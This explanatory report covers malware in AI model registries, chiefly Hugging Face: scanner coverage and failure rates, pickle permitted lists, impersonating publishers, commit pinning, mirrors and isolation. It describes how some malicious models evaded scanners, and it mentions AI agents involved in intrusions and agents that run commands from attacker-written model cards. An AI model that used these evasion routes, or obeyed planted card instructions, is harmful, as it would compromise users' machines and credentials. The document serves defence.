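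## How much do malware scanners catch?

Hugging Face also shows scan results beside a model's files. Uploaders can put the harmful part of a model where the scanners don't check, though they can't buy a good result as they can buy likes.

### Which scanner looks for what

By late 2025 the site showed results from five scanners:

| Scanner | Provider | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Cisco | Known malware in any file, and risky code in common pickle-based model files |
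| Picklescan | Hugging Face, with Microsoft | Dangerous imports in pickle files |
| Guardian | Protect AI | Anything that could run code, in pickle, Keras, TensorFlow and several other formats |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog | Code in model files that appears to be malicious |
| VirusTotal | VirusTotal | Matches with a threat-intelligence service's records of harmful files |

ClamAV is an ordinary antivirus program that recognises malware mainly by signatures, which are patterns taken from samples researchers have already studied. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV checks every file in a repository whenever someone commits a change. It used to miss attacks through pickle files, but Cisco has since extended it to cover them.

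Picklescan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would import. Hugging Face displays this list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries. It maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and does not audit Python packages.

Guardian flags any model that can run code, whatever the code does, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent (Protect AI, *4M Models Scanned*, 2025). JFrog's scanner extracts the code and tries to judge whether it is malicious, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes as a way to reduce false alarms. The two scanners can therefore disagree about a Keras model with a Lambda layer, a part of the network written as ordinary Python code, because many Lambda layers are harmless.

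JFrog's scanner also checks GGUF files for code that runs while the model is in use. This check may not cover chat templates like those in the November 2026 campaigns, which only added text to the model's input.

VirusTotal (2025) links its results to a public report on each file, so a user can see why it considers the file unsafe.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Picklescan raises an alarm if a pickle file imports any function on a list of forbidden ones, and anything missing from the list passes. The list can never be complete, because a pickle file can call any function in Python or in the packages installed on the user's machine, and developers release new packages every day. Some functions that look harmless can also call a dangerous one. Protect AI's reward programme for outside researchers received more than 200 reports of new weaknesses in model files in about six months.

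A loading program can instead use a list of permitted functions. It runs only those functions and refuses all others, including ones that nobody has yet thought to use in an attack. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting works this way. The most common error is refusing a harmless model that needs an unlisted function.

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that setting on the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered weights only in pickle format. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 15.4% contained at least one model that the setting blocked. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn the setting off so that their models will load, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

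Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate permitted list for each software library. It analyses the library's source code to find what kinds of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. It then replaces Python's usual pickle loader with one that enforces the list. When a model refers to an unlisted function, the loader substitutes an inert placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use that placeholder, so a harmless model can still load if it contains an unlisted function that is never used.

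Making a list took a median of 14 seconds and doesn't need repeating until the library changes. Enforcing the list typically slowed loading by less than 2%.

### Tests on the same files

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. Some of the malicious models came from real attacks and others were synthetic. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) later used the same collection to test Picklescan and ModelShield, a new detector that runs a model and monitors its behavior.

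| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Forbidden list | 5 (6.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner | Forbidden list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model, with a forbidden list of actions | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches its behaviour | 37 (44.0%) | 0 |
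| `weights_only` | One permitted list for all models | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

PickleBall's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which models are tested. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 44 were made with two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition software, mostly because those models used inconsistent names for the same functions. It blocked seven of the 189 harmless models made with other software, or 3.7%. The collection was also unusually difficult for `weights_only`, which refused every model from four of the 16 libraries and none from the rest.

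The tools that run a model raised no false alarms, but they can detect only what happens during the test. ModelShield missed five malicious files because its test machine lacked software they needed, and caught all five once the researchers installed it. It also missed four files written for Windows and four that crashed before doing anything. One of the 84 turned out to contain no harmful code, so both permitted lists seem to have blocked one more harmless model than the table shows.

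Permitted lists had a perfect score against 84 known files, but an attacker who knew the list might still combine functions on it to do harm. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether that is possible. `weights_only` also had a flaw in 2025. These results apply only to pickle, but that format is still common. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model.

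### How many warnings are false

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about one affected model for every 27 repositories. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags code whatever its purpose, so the 51,700 are models that could run code. Protect AI did not report how many of them were malicious.

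Malicious models were probably a very small share of those that Protect AI flagged. At Zhao and colleagues' 2024 rate of one malicious model in 7,700, which is probably too low, 1.41 million repositories would contain about 180 malicious models, well under 1% of the number flagged.

JFrog (2025) examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. A common cause of the false alarms was `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but image-recognition models routinely use it to find their own parts. More than 28,000 models had the milder label "suspicious", many because they contained a Lambda layer. One of these legitimate models had three million downloads a month. JFrog warns that people learn to ignore a label they see so often.

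The 96% figure is compatible with the much lower error rates in the table. A quarter of the test files were malicious, which helps explain why 79 of Picklescan's 95 alarms were correct. Malicious models are far rarer on Hugging Face, so most alarms there are false, as they are with name checks.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face gives each file the most severe label that any of its scanners assigned. The site therefore warns users about a threat even if only one scanner detects it, but it also warns them about a harmless file if one scanner flags it by mistake.

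Several of these figures come from companies that sell scanners. JFrog published the 96% figure when it announced that its own scanner was joining the site, and presented that scanner as the remedy. Protect AI would count some of JFrog's "false positives" as correct warnings, because it considers any code in a model file a risk. Researchers who build a new tool also have an interest in the outcome, but Kellas and colleagues used a fixed set of files, so others could repeat their test.

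### Malicious models that passed

In the best-documented failures, the harmful part was somewhere the scanners didn't examine, or the model fetched it later.

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models, apparently tests, containing code that would give an outsider control of the user's machine, heise online reported. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. The files used an unusual form of compression, which probably kept the scanner Picklescan from reading them. They were also damaged. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs instructions in order, so it may execute harmful ones before it reaches the damage.

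PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open the two files either. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in damaged files. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the files had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*.

A similar mismatch between scanner and loader occurred in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, that was separate from the Qwen2 campaign of that autumn. Its pickle file used an old layout that PyTorch still opens but that the scanners apparently could not read. The code inside was not obfuscated and would have opened a reverse shell.

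When researchers found the model on 30 March, three days after the first upload, every scanner on the page showed either "No issue" or "Queued". The researchers counted this as a failure by every scanner, but those showing "Queued" had not yet reached a verdict. The model had 108 downloads by then, and Hugging Face removed it after the researchers reported it.

A much simpler check, comparing the file's size with the model's configuration, would have exposed the fake. The configuration described a language model with 24 layers, which the researchers estimated would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes.

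JFrog describes a model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, that was labeled "safe" even though opening it made the computer download and load a second, malicious model. The first file contained only a function for loading models, which was not on the scanner's list of forbidden functions.

In the Qwen2 campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026, the harmful code was in Python files beside the supposed model. Antipov reports that Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code did. In November, the ARTEX agent's second model also consisted of Python files without weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it, according to ThreatRoundup.

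Scanners that inspect model weights are of little use against attacks that don't involve the weights. A scanner could also examine a repository's Python files, but it would have to distinguish malicious code from the custom code in tens of thousands of legitimate repositories.

`Mir2k` hid programs at the end of GGUF files. Düzgün found that ordinary antivirus engines missed the compressed copy because compression had removed every recognisable signature. The software that runs GGUF models gave no warning either, because it ignores anything after the weights.

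Protect AI reported a missed detection in 2024 that doesn't clearly fit this pattern. Its ModelScan tool found a forbidden function in `alshaya/mobilenet`, the fake retailer's model, but Hugging Face's scan showed no problem. Protect AI did not explain why the results differed.

Scanners can sometimes catch a file that downloads malware rather than containing it. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several pickle files on Hugging Face that downloaded a remote-control program when somebody opened them. The files contained the commands to fetch the program but not the program itself, and Hugging Face had put warnings on them.

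### What the labels mean

"No issue" means that one scanner finished and found nothing it recognised. It doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the model, and the scanner may not have been able to read the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested malicious files in Skops, a format that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported, and the site labelled them "Safe".

People can download a file while its scan is still in the queue. Hugging Face says scanning can take up to a few minutes, but the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 still had scans in the queue almost two days after its last change. A file with no malware badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed with an error. Users can't tell which from the missing badge, so it is safer to treat the file as unscanned.

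Hugging Face warns users about files it flags as unsafe, but Checkmarx noted in 2024 that people could still download and load them. In *unsafe-model*, Hugging Face's repository for testing this feature, the flagged file is still listed under the message "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe". Hugging Face advises repository owners to remove flagged files, but this does little to protect users if the owner is the attacker.

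A flagged model has a warning on its web page, but Protect AI found in 2024 that a script could download and load the model without any notice to the user. According to a 2025 forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, developers can check the scan results first through Hugging Face's Python library, which can return them with the list of a repository's files, but the option is off by default.

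## What have registries changed since 2023?

Besides adding scanners, Hugging Face has moved its software away from pickle files and given publishers safer ways to log in and upload. But none of its main changes prevents a stranger from registering a name that resembles a publisher's.

| Date | Change at Hugging Face | Attack it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Transformers installs Safetensors and loads that format | Code in pickle files | Default |
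| 2024 | End of organisation tokens | Leaked tokens | Compulsory |
| By August 2024 | Tokens that work only for chosen repositories | Leaked tokens | Optional, unless a paying organisation requires them |
| August 2024 to late 2025 | Scanners from Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal | Harmful files | Automatic, but people can still download flagged files |
| January 2026 | Transformers 5 no longer saves weights as pickle | Code in pickle files | Compulsory in that version |
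| June 2026 | Automated uploads without a stored token | Leaked tokens | Optional |
| June 2026 | Service accounts for automated work | Leaked tokens | Optional, on the Enterprise plan only |
| By November 2026 | Passkeys | Stolen passwords | Optional |

### Weight formats and scanning

The move to Safetensors began with an outside audit. Two consultants reviewed it from 20 to 24 March 2023, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). EleutherAI wrote that the results allowed it, Hugging Face and Stability AI to move towards making Safetensors the default format for saved models. When Hugging Face made Safetensors a required part of Transformers, a reviewer noted that the library would now load safetensors files but still save in the old format.

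According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, the change came because the company considered the risk of running malicious code acceptable when machine learning was young, but not once sharing models had become central to the field.

Transformers 5, released in late January 2026, removed the option to save weights as pickle. NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0* lists it as the library's first major release in five years. Removing the option broke some other software. In *The Breaking Change*, alm0stsurely (2026) describes repairing LlamaFactory, a popular program for adapting language models, which could no longer upload its results because it still tried to set that option.

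The new version limits only what Transformers saves, so an attacker can still make a pickle file with other software and upload it to the Hub. Several of the best-known attacks of 2026, including the fake OpenAI release, did not need pickle.

Hugging Face also expanded its scanning. *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists three automatic scans as of August 2024: ClamAV, Picklescan and TruffleHog, which looks for passwords and tokens that people have uploaded by mistake. Hugging Face added scans from Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal over the next year or so. Protect AI and JFrog had each already published cases that Hugging Face's own scans missed.

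### Tokens and logins

The main changes to access tokens came after Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces in 2024. The intruder may have reached private models, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company responded by removing organisation tokens, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and by improving its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

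Hugging Face also planned to retire its "classic" read and write tokens once newer fine-grained tokens could do everything the classic ones did. A classic write token can change every repository its owner can change, including those of an organisation. A fine-grained token can be restricted to a single model, which limits the damage if the token is stolen.

Hugging Face still offered classic tokens in August 2026, although its *User access tokens* documentation recommended using only fine-grained tokens for production work. Organisations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans could refuse classic tokens and require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one.

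Hugging Face emails the owner when its scan finds a working token, but OpenAI's agents still found usable tokens in a public dataset in July 2026. In 2023, Lanyado had to contact the affected users and organisations, but by August 2026 anyone who found somebody else's Hugging Face token could cancel it by sending it to a special address. The reply is the same whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use the service to test stolen tokens.

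Two-factor login is still optional for most users. Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* describes a one-time code from an app, which users enter after their password. By mid-November 2026, Hugging Face had added passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint, face, screen lock or security key. Hugging Face says Team and Enterprise organisations can require their members to use two-factor login. These measures protect against stolen passwords but not stolen tokens, because a program can use a token without logging in.

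### Trusted publishing

The most useful recent change for publishers is that they can upload models automatically without storing a token. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced this on 8 June and compared it to trusted publishing on PyPI and npm. PyPI had introduced trusted publishing more than three years earlier, in *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (2023).

A publisher first tells Hugging Face which outside project may upload to a model, for example a particular GitHub repository, branch and build process. When that process runs, GitHub issues a short-lived signed statement describing it. The process sends the statement to Hugging Face, which checks the signature and compares the details with the publisher's settings. If the details match exactly, Hugging Face returns a temporary token.

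Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains that the temporary token lasts one hour and can change only one repository. An ordinary token works until it is revoked. A thief could still use a stolen temporary token to upload a malicious version within the hour, but a temporary token left in public code won't expose an account for years. Publishers get the full benefit only if they also revoke their old tokens.

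Trusted publishing doesn't protect a publisher whose build process is insecure. PyPI's *Security model* warns that a weakness there can be equivalent to a stolen credential. Attackers did serious damage this way in May 2026, when they hijacked TanStack's release process. Hugging Face's example also identifies the GitHub repository by name, so if a publisher later gave up its GitHub account, a stranger who registered the same account name might be able to upload to the publisher's model.

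### After the attacks of 2026

Hugging Face removed `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` by 8 May 2026. The company's changelog from 28 May to 30 June lists five changes, none of which compares new names with existing ones. Two were trusted publishing and service accounts, the latter described by Hugging Face as identities that belong to an organisation rather than an employee. Neither would have hindered the impostor, who used their own account. The other three were a filter for base models, a filter for hardware, and a feedback menu.

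By November, visitors could also filter the site's models by author, and a card showed whose models they were browsing. The filter and card help people who start from the right publisher's profile, but not those who find an impostor through search or the trending list.

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face closed two weaknesses in how it processed datasets, one involving a dataset's loading script and the other a template in a dataset's configuration. It also put stricter controls on its clusters. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

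These are internal measures, and the disclosure announces no new rules for names or publishers.

### What the terms forbid

Hugging Face's rules already cover much of what the impostors did. Its *Terms of Service* (2022), which took effect on 15 September 2022, forbid misleading content and require accurate account information. Anyone who opens an account for an organisation also declares that they have the authority to act for it. Whoever opened the false Visa and SpaceX accounts presumably made that declaration untruthfully, but Hugging Face does not appear to check such declarations.

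Under Hugging Face's terms, users download content at their own risk. The terms limit the company's liability for free services to $50, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

A separate content policy, dated 10 April 2025, bans malware and cryptocurrency mining. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* quotes a clause that also bans encouraging people to manipulate the site's figures, for example by offering rewards for likes. The inflated likes on the false OpenAI release probably broke this policy even if nobody was paid for them.

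ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, began tracking Hugging Face's content policy on 11 May 2026, three days after the impostor's removal. Its *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no change up to 21 October. The policy requires people to take precautions before they upload, but only against material that could help someone produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content.

Hugging Face relies partly on users to report violations. Its *Moderation* page lists four reasons for reporting a repository: ethical issues, legal issues, the repository not working, and "other". There is no separate category for malware or impersonation. The report opens a public discussion, which can warn other users but also alerts the attacker.

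Other sites have clearer rules about names. GitHub forbids deceptively similar names for users, organisations and other namespaces. npm's *Dispute Resolution* forbids registering a name only to reserve it, although npm doesn't search for such names itself. Hugging Face's terms don't appear to contain an equivalent. A rule like npm's would have given Hugging Face a reason to remove `Mir2k`'s empty repositories before anyone found malware in the account.

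ClawHub, a registry of skills for AI agents, has a formal procedure for disputes. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lets a company or project ask staff to review a misleading name, which staff may then transfer, rename, hide or quarantine. Hugging Face has no such published procedure for a company whose name somebody else has taken. Even for renaming one's own organisation, a user in *How to change your username* found only scattered clues and the support team's email address.

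### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the companies have not announced any resulting changes to these rules. Nvidia signed the deal on 2 September 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

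Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also expects Nvidia to help improve safety and reliability, but names no specific measures. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, so it has the experience to introduce signing on Hugging Face, but the announcement doesn't mention signatures or checks on publishers.

The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal, according to Reuters. Officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026).

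### Other registries

ModelScope, Ollama, Kaggle and Azure have made few publicly documented changes of this kind. One exception is Google's signing prototype for Kaggle. Google also checks its Vertex AI catalogue daily for missing authors. ModelScope removed accounts linked to the fake Qwen2 models after complaints, but this reveals little about its general rules.

Software registries have done more than Hugging Face to protect publishers' accounts. PyPI has required two-factor login for all users since January 2024, and npm began requiring it in 2022 for maintainers of its most popular packages. Hugging Face still lets the publisher of a model with millions of downloads log in with only a password, unless their organisation requires more.

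PyPI can also quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. Hugging Face can disable a repository but has not published a comparable procedure for suspicious repositories, which may stay available while staff decide what to do.

npm has added a further safeguard to trusted publishing. npm's *Trusted publishers* says that configurations created after 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, and that maintainers can choose whether to permit direct publishing as well. In staged publishing, a new version waits for a maintainer's approval before users can install it. An attacker who hijacked only the build process would therefore still need that approval. Hugging Face's trusted publishing has no such step in its documented procedure, and the new files go straight into the repository.

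### Should registries vet publishers?

5stars217 worries more about the Hugging Face features that lead people to run malicious models than about malicious models sitting there unused. They think the worst of these features is how easily an outsider can create an organisation in a company's name. Their proposed email-domain check would make this much harder.

Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* makes a case for vetting by contrasting Hugging Face with mobile app stores, which have invested heavily in automatic and manual reviews. AI platforms grew out of academic publishing, where people valued easy sharing, and the article argues that their security has not kept up with their commercial importance.

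A domain check would be the easier reform, but it would stop only some impostors. It could have blocked false accounts for well-known companies such as Visa, but probably not `Open-OSS`, which didn't use OpenAI's exact name, or `Mir2k`, which didn't claim to represent a company.

Reviewing every upload could catch more, but would take far more staff time. Spending ten minutes on each of a month's new model repositories would take almost 17,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff. Ten minutes might be enough to notice a suspicious script, but not to test a model's behaviour. Later changes to the files would need review too. `Mir2k`, for example, added the harmful templates after publishing the models.

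Hugging Face has long defended open participation. It argues in its documentation that no single company can "solve AI" and that progress depends on sharing knowledge and resources. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) favours open discussion between users and repository owners, with the company "intervening only when necessary". These general principles were not written in reply to 5stars217's proposal, and a domain check on company names would not necessarily conflict with them.

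Stricter rules could still exclude useful contributors. Many developers have no web domain, and some publish under pseudonyms. TheBloke's model conversions became popular without a company's name attached. If Hugging Face required everyone to prove their identity, some of these people might stop publishing or move to a site with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face could avoid this by checking only accounts that claim to represent a company.

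Even that narrower rule would require someone to judge individual cases and hear complaints about the decisions. For example, Hugging Face staff run the `google-bert` account, which Google doesn't own. Under GitHub's policy, a similar username is not necessarily impersonation, and GitHub considers the context.

Hugging Face's past moderation gives critics some reason to worry about how it would use that power. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed several models imitating the Chinese president's singing voice but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder personally removed one of the Xi models, partly on the ground that Hugging Face's terms forbid impersonation without consent. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from the news site Transformer, describes the opposite problem, with dozens of models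 for making pornographic images of female celebrities staying online although the content policy forbids them.

Both cases concern what models produce rather than who published them, but a registry could apply naming rules just as unevenly. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the registry, with more than 500 models there, and as owner it would have the final say over its competitors' accounts.

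Some of the software registries' measures largely avoid this dispute. Two-factor login doesn't require a real name or a web domain, so an anonymous developer can use it as easily as a large company. Quarantine affects only projects already under suspicion. Neither would stop someone from opening another account like `facebook-llama`, but quarantine could reduce the number of people who download its models before staff decide what to do.

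## What can downloaders do for themselves?

Users can protect themselves without waiting for Hugging Face to change its rules. They can pin each model to an exact version and restrict which model names their software may request. They can also run models on a machine with nothing worth stealing, which limits the damage if a harmful one still gets through.

### Pinning

A commit hash works as a pin because Git computes it from everything in the repository. Git hashes each file, lists the file names and hashes in a "tree", and hashes that list. It then combines the result with a few other details:

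commit hash = *H*(tree hash, previous commit's hash, author, date, message)

Model weights are usually too large for Git itself, so the repository holds a small pointer file with the SHA-256 hash of each weight file. Changing a single weight changes the pointer, then the tree, and then the commit hash.

Hugging Face recommends pinning any model that comes with its own Python code, and gives this example:

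`from_pretrained("sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True, revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292")`

A stranger who registers an abandoned name can't upload different files under the old hash, so a call pinned to that hash fails instead of loading the stranger's model. If the stranger re-uploads the original repository, the call works again but loads the original files. A thief with a stolen token can publish a new version, but pinned programs ignore it because it has a new hash.

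A branch or tag doesn't give the same protection as a commit hash, because anyone who controls the repository can move it to another version. It is safer to copy the hash from the history of the `main` branch than from a tutorial. Hugging Face stores changes proposed by strangers in the repository they target, each with its own commit hash, so a malicious tutorial could combine a genuine model name with the hash of an attacker's proposal.

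The loading call requests a version from the Hub and accepts whatever files it receives, so an intruder who controlled the Hub's servers might return other files. Hugging Face's command-line tool can check downloaded files, according to Open Skill Index's *hf-cli*, but it compares them with checksums from the Hub. For an independent check, users can save the SHA-256 hashes of the files they reviewed and compare later downloads with those.

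Pinning doesn't help if the first choice was an impostor. Pinning `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` would have delivered the same malicious repository every time. The malware could still have changed, because the repository's script fetched its commands from another website.

### How many projects pin

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined the February 2024 code of 401 open-source applications that used models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub and had at least 100 GitHub stars. Only 47 of the applications (12%) specified a model version. That count includes applications that used tags, so the share that used a commit hash may be lower.

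The figure is almost three years old and leaves out companies' private code. There seems to be no comparable count of users who verify hashes or signatures.

The same study found that 236 of the applications (59%) named their models only in the source code, not in a configuration file or the documentation. A company that wants to know which models it depends on therefore has to search its code. Unit 42 advises including default settings and comments in that search, since reusable names turned up there too.

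### Files outside the pin

A model's code can come from a second repository. Nomic's `nomic-embed-text-v1.5`, which turns text into numbers for searching, needs Python files from `nomic-ai/nomic-bert-2048`. The `revision` setting pins only the model's own repository to a chosen version. Downloaders can pin the code repository with a separate setting, `code_revision`, which defaults to the latest version.

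Changes to the second repository can reach users quickly. In *JXM Update ba22e9d Generates Error*, jfroggatt-tech2r reported a failure about an hour after the publisher renamed part of Nomic's shared code. A commenter complained in a reply that the new file had downloaded automatically and broken a running application. The change was an honest mistake and the publisher reversed it, but a malicious change would have spread the same way.

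Even when users set `code_revision`, other software may ignore it. In *code_revision problem with ST*, a user found that the Sentence Transformers library removed the setting before it reached the model's code.

Saving a local copy doesn't always help either. The GitHub issue *Loading a .save()'d model with revision and trust_remote_code* describes a developer who pinned a Nomic model, saved it and packed it into a container that was supposed to run without the internet. The container still downloaded and ran the model's Python code at every start, because the saved configuration pointed to the online repository. To stop this, the developer had to copy the code into the container and edit the configuration.

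The model server vLLM had a broader version of this problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) records that before version 0.22.0, vLLM could load code, GGUF files and some weights from the latest version even when the operator had pinned an older one. Miggo's *CVE-2026-47155* gives the example of Kimi-Audio, a speech model for which vLLM applied the pin to the main weights but not to the part that processes sound, in the same repository. An operator could have reviewed one version of that part and served another. The advisory reports no real attack that used the flaw.

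A model's own code can download more files. Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 places in the custom code on Hugging Face where the tool Bandit warned of an unsafe download from the Hub. Bandit gives this warning when code doesn't pin the download to a specific version.

Some of these references are easy to find in a model's configuration file, where the `auto_map` entry lists the Python code to load. If a repository name followed by two hyphens appears there, the code comes from that repository. The configuration in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, for example, points to `Snowflake/snowflake-arctic-embed-m-long`. Downloads hidden inside the Python files are harder to find, because someone has to read the code or block its internet access.

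### Missed fixes

A pinned program also misses fixes. If a publisher removes an unsafe function from a model's Python code, pinned programs keep using the old version until somebody changes the hash. Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* therefore recommends pinning for models that need `trust_remote_code` and for applications whose security rules require it, but not in every case.

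For most software in regular use, pinning a model to a commit hash seems worth the effort. Weights in safetensors format rarely need an urgent security fix, while an unpinned call accepts whatever the account's current owner uploads. But someone has to check for new versions, read the changes to the code and templates, and update the hash. Pinning a model also doesn't remove the need to update the loading library, where many of the known flaws have been.

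### Mirrors and approved lists

A company can keep its own copies of models on an internal server, called a mirror. Under JFrog's instructions for its mirror, users set the `HF_ENDPOINT` variable to an internal address, and the download command then sends its requests there. The mirror can check each requested name against a list of approved models and return the stored copy or refuse the request.

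Some mirrors fetch whatever anyone requests and keep a copy. They give no protection against impostors, and may still serve a malicious model after Hugging Face has removed it. Unit 42 recommends copying a model only after scanning and verifying it.

The protection depends on what the list contains:

| The list approves | Impostor's account | Reused namespace | Intruder in the genuine account | Work for each new version |
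|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Stops it | No effect | No effect | None |
| Model names | Stops it | No effect | No effect | None |
| Model names with commit hashes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops changes made after approval | One review |

All three lists fail if the person who approves an entry mistakes an impostor for the publisher. The approver should therefore be someone other than the person who wants the model, and should look up the publisher independently. Recording where each name came from helps a later reviewer check it.

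Commercial services offer parts of this. Cloudsmith sells a registry that applies a company's rules to models from Hugging Face. Fireworks AI runs models on its own servers for customers, and its *Model access policy* describes how their administrators can deny every model by default and then approve some. Until an administrator sets such a policy, everyone on the account can use every model.

A company shouldn't approve everything in its cloud provider's catalogue, because catalogues can pass on a bad source. Google's and Microsoft's catalogues both listed models whose names a stranger could register. A company can avoid relying on the catalogue by approving the original publisher and a specific hash, if the catalogue lets customers choose the version.

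A mirror can also block any version it first detected less than, say, a week ago. That rule would have blocked `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` and the two models that the ARTEX agent built, all of which Hugging Face removed within days. It would not have blocked the six related repositories under `anthfu`, which were almost two weeks old when HiddenLayer found them.

Any developer or program can change the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting, so the company has to block direct connections to Hugging Face and other registries to enforce the list. Hugging Face also offers a weaker control, which can require people on the company's network to log in and can block content the company chooses, such as Spaces.

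### Isolation

An isolated machine has no passwords, cloud keys or private data and can't connect to the internet. Someone downloads the model on another computer, without loading it, and copies the files across. Any code in the model that tries to steal credentials will find none and won't be able to send anything out.

Turning off `trust_remote_code` is not enough protection on its own. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that some versions of vLLM ignored the option and ran a repository's Python code when the server started. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another vLLM flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face.

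In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a milder problem in Transformers, which saved one kind of Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. In its reply, Hugging Face advised users who couldn't update to set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on machines that already had their weights. This setting stops Hugging Face's library from connecting to the Hub, but malicious code can ignore it, so something outside the program has to block connections.

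Loading a model on an isolated machine also reveals hidden downloads. In the forum thread *Could not locate the configuration_hf_nomic_bert.py*, a user on a server without access to Hugging Face couldn't load a Nomic model because its code was in a second repository. On a connected machine, the user might not have noticed the download.

A model that behaves well in isolation may still be malicious. According to HiddenLayer, the malware from `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` looked for signs of a virtual machine, such as a small disk or little memory. Malware can use such checks to stay inactive while researchers are watching. One script in the fake Qwen2 campaign could break out of a container, so a separate machine or a well-configured virtual machine is safer than a container for running a model from an unknown source.

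Isolation doesn't correct false answers from altered weights or a malicious chat template. It is also hard to maintain once the model does useful work. For example, an AI agent that books travel needs internet access and a way to pay. A company using such an agent can allow only the connections the job requires and give the agent a payment card with a low limit.

Deleting the repository isn't enough once a harmful file has run on an ordinary computer. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake OpenAI model on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and token stored on it. They also needed to cancel their browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let a thief in without a password or a second login step.

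### Agents that choose their own models

An AI agent may choose, download and load a model without anyone opening its web page. Many of the registries' warnings then go unseen. Siddiq and colleagues found that Hugging Face displays its banners and file warnings on the website, while the loading code on model cards includes no warning about `trust_remote_code`.

Agents read model cards, which an attacker can write. A person might question a card that asks them to run `loader.py`, but an agent with permission to run commands might just run it. Agents also guess names, and the coding assistant that Spira and colleagues tested often skipped the web search that would have corrected its guess. Telling an agent to search or verify checksums is therefore not a dependable control.

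The download system itself should refuse unapproved names, require a commit hash, reject pickle files and keep `trust_remote_code` off. It should also wait for the registry's scans to finish, since an agent can request a file within seconds of its upload. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the approved list or change these settings.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* keeps a list of models with a fixed version of each. If a model isn't on the list, the program stops with an error in strict mode. In normal mode, it logs a warning and loads the latest version. The warning may be enough for a developer who is watching the log, but an unattended agent needs strict mode.

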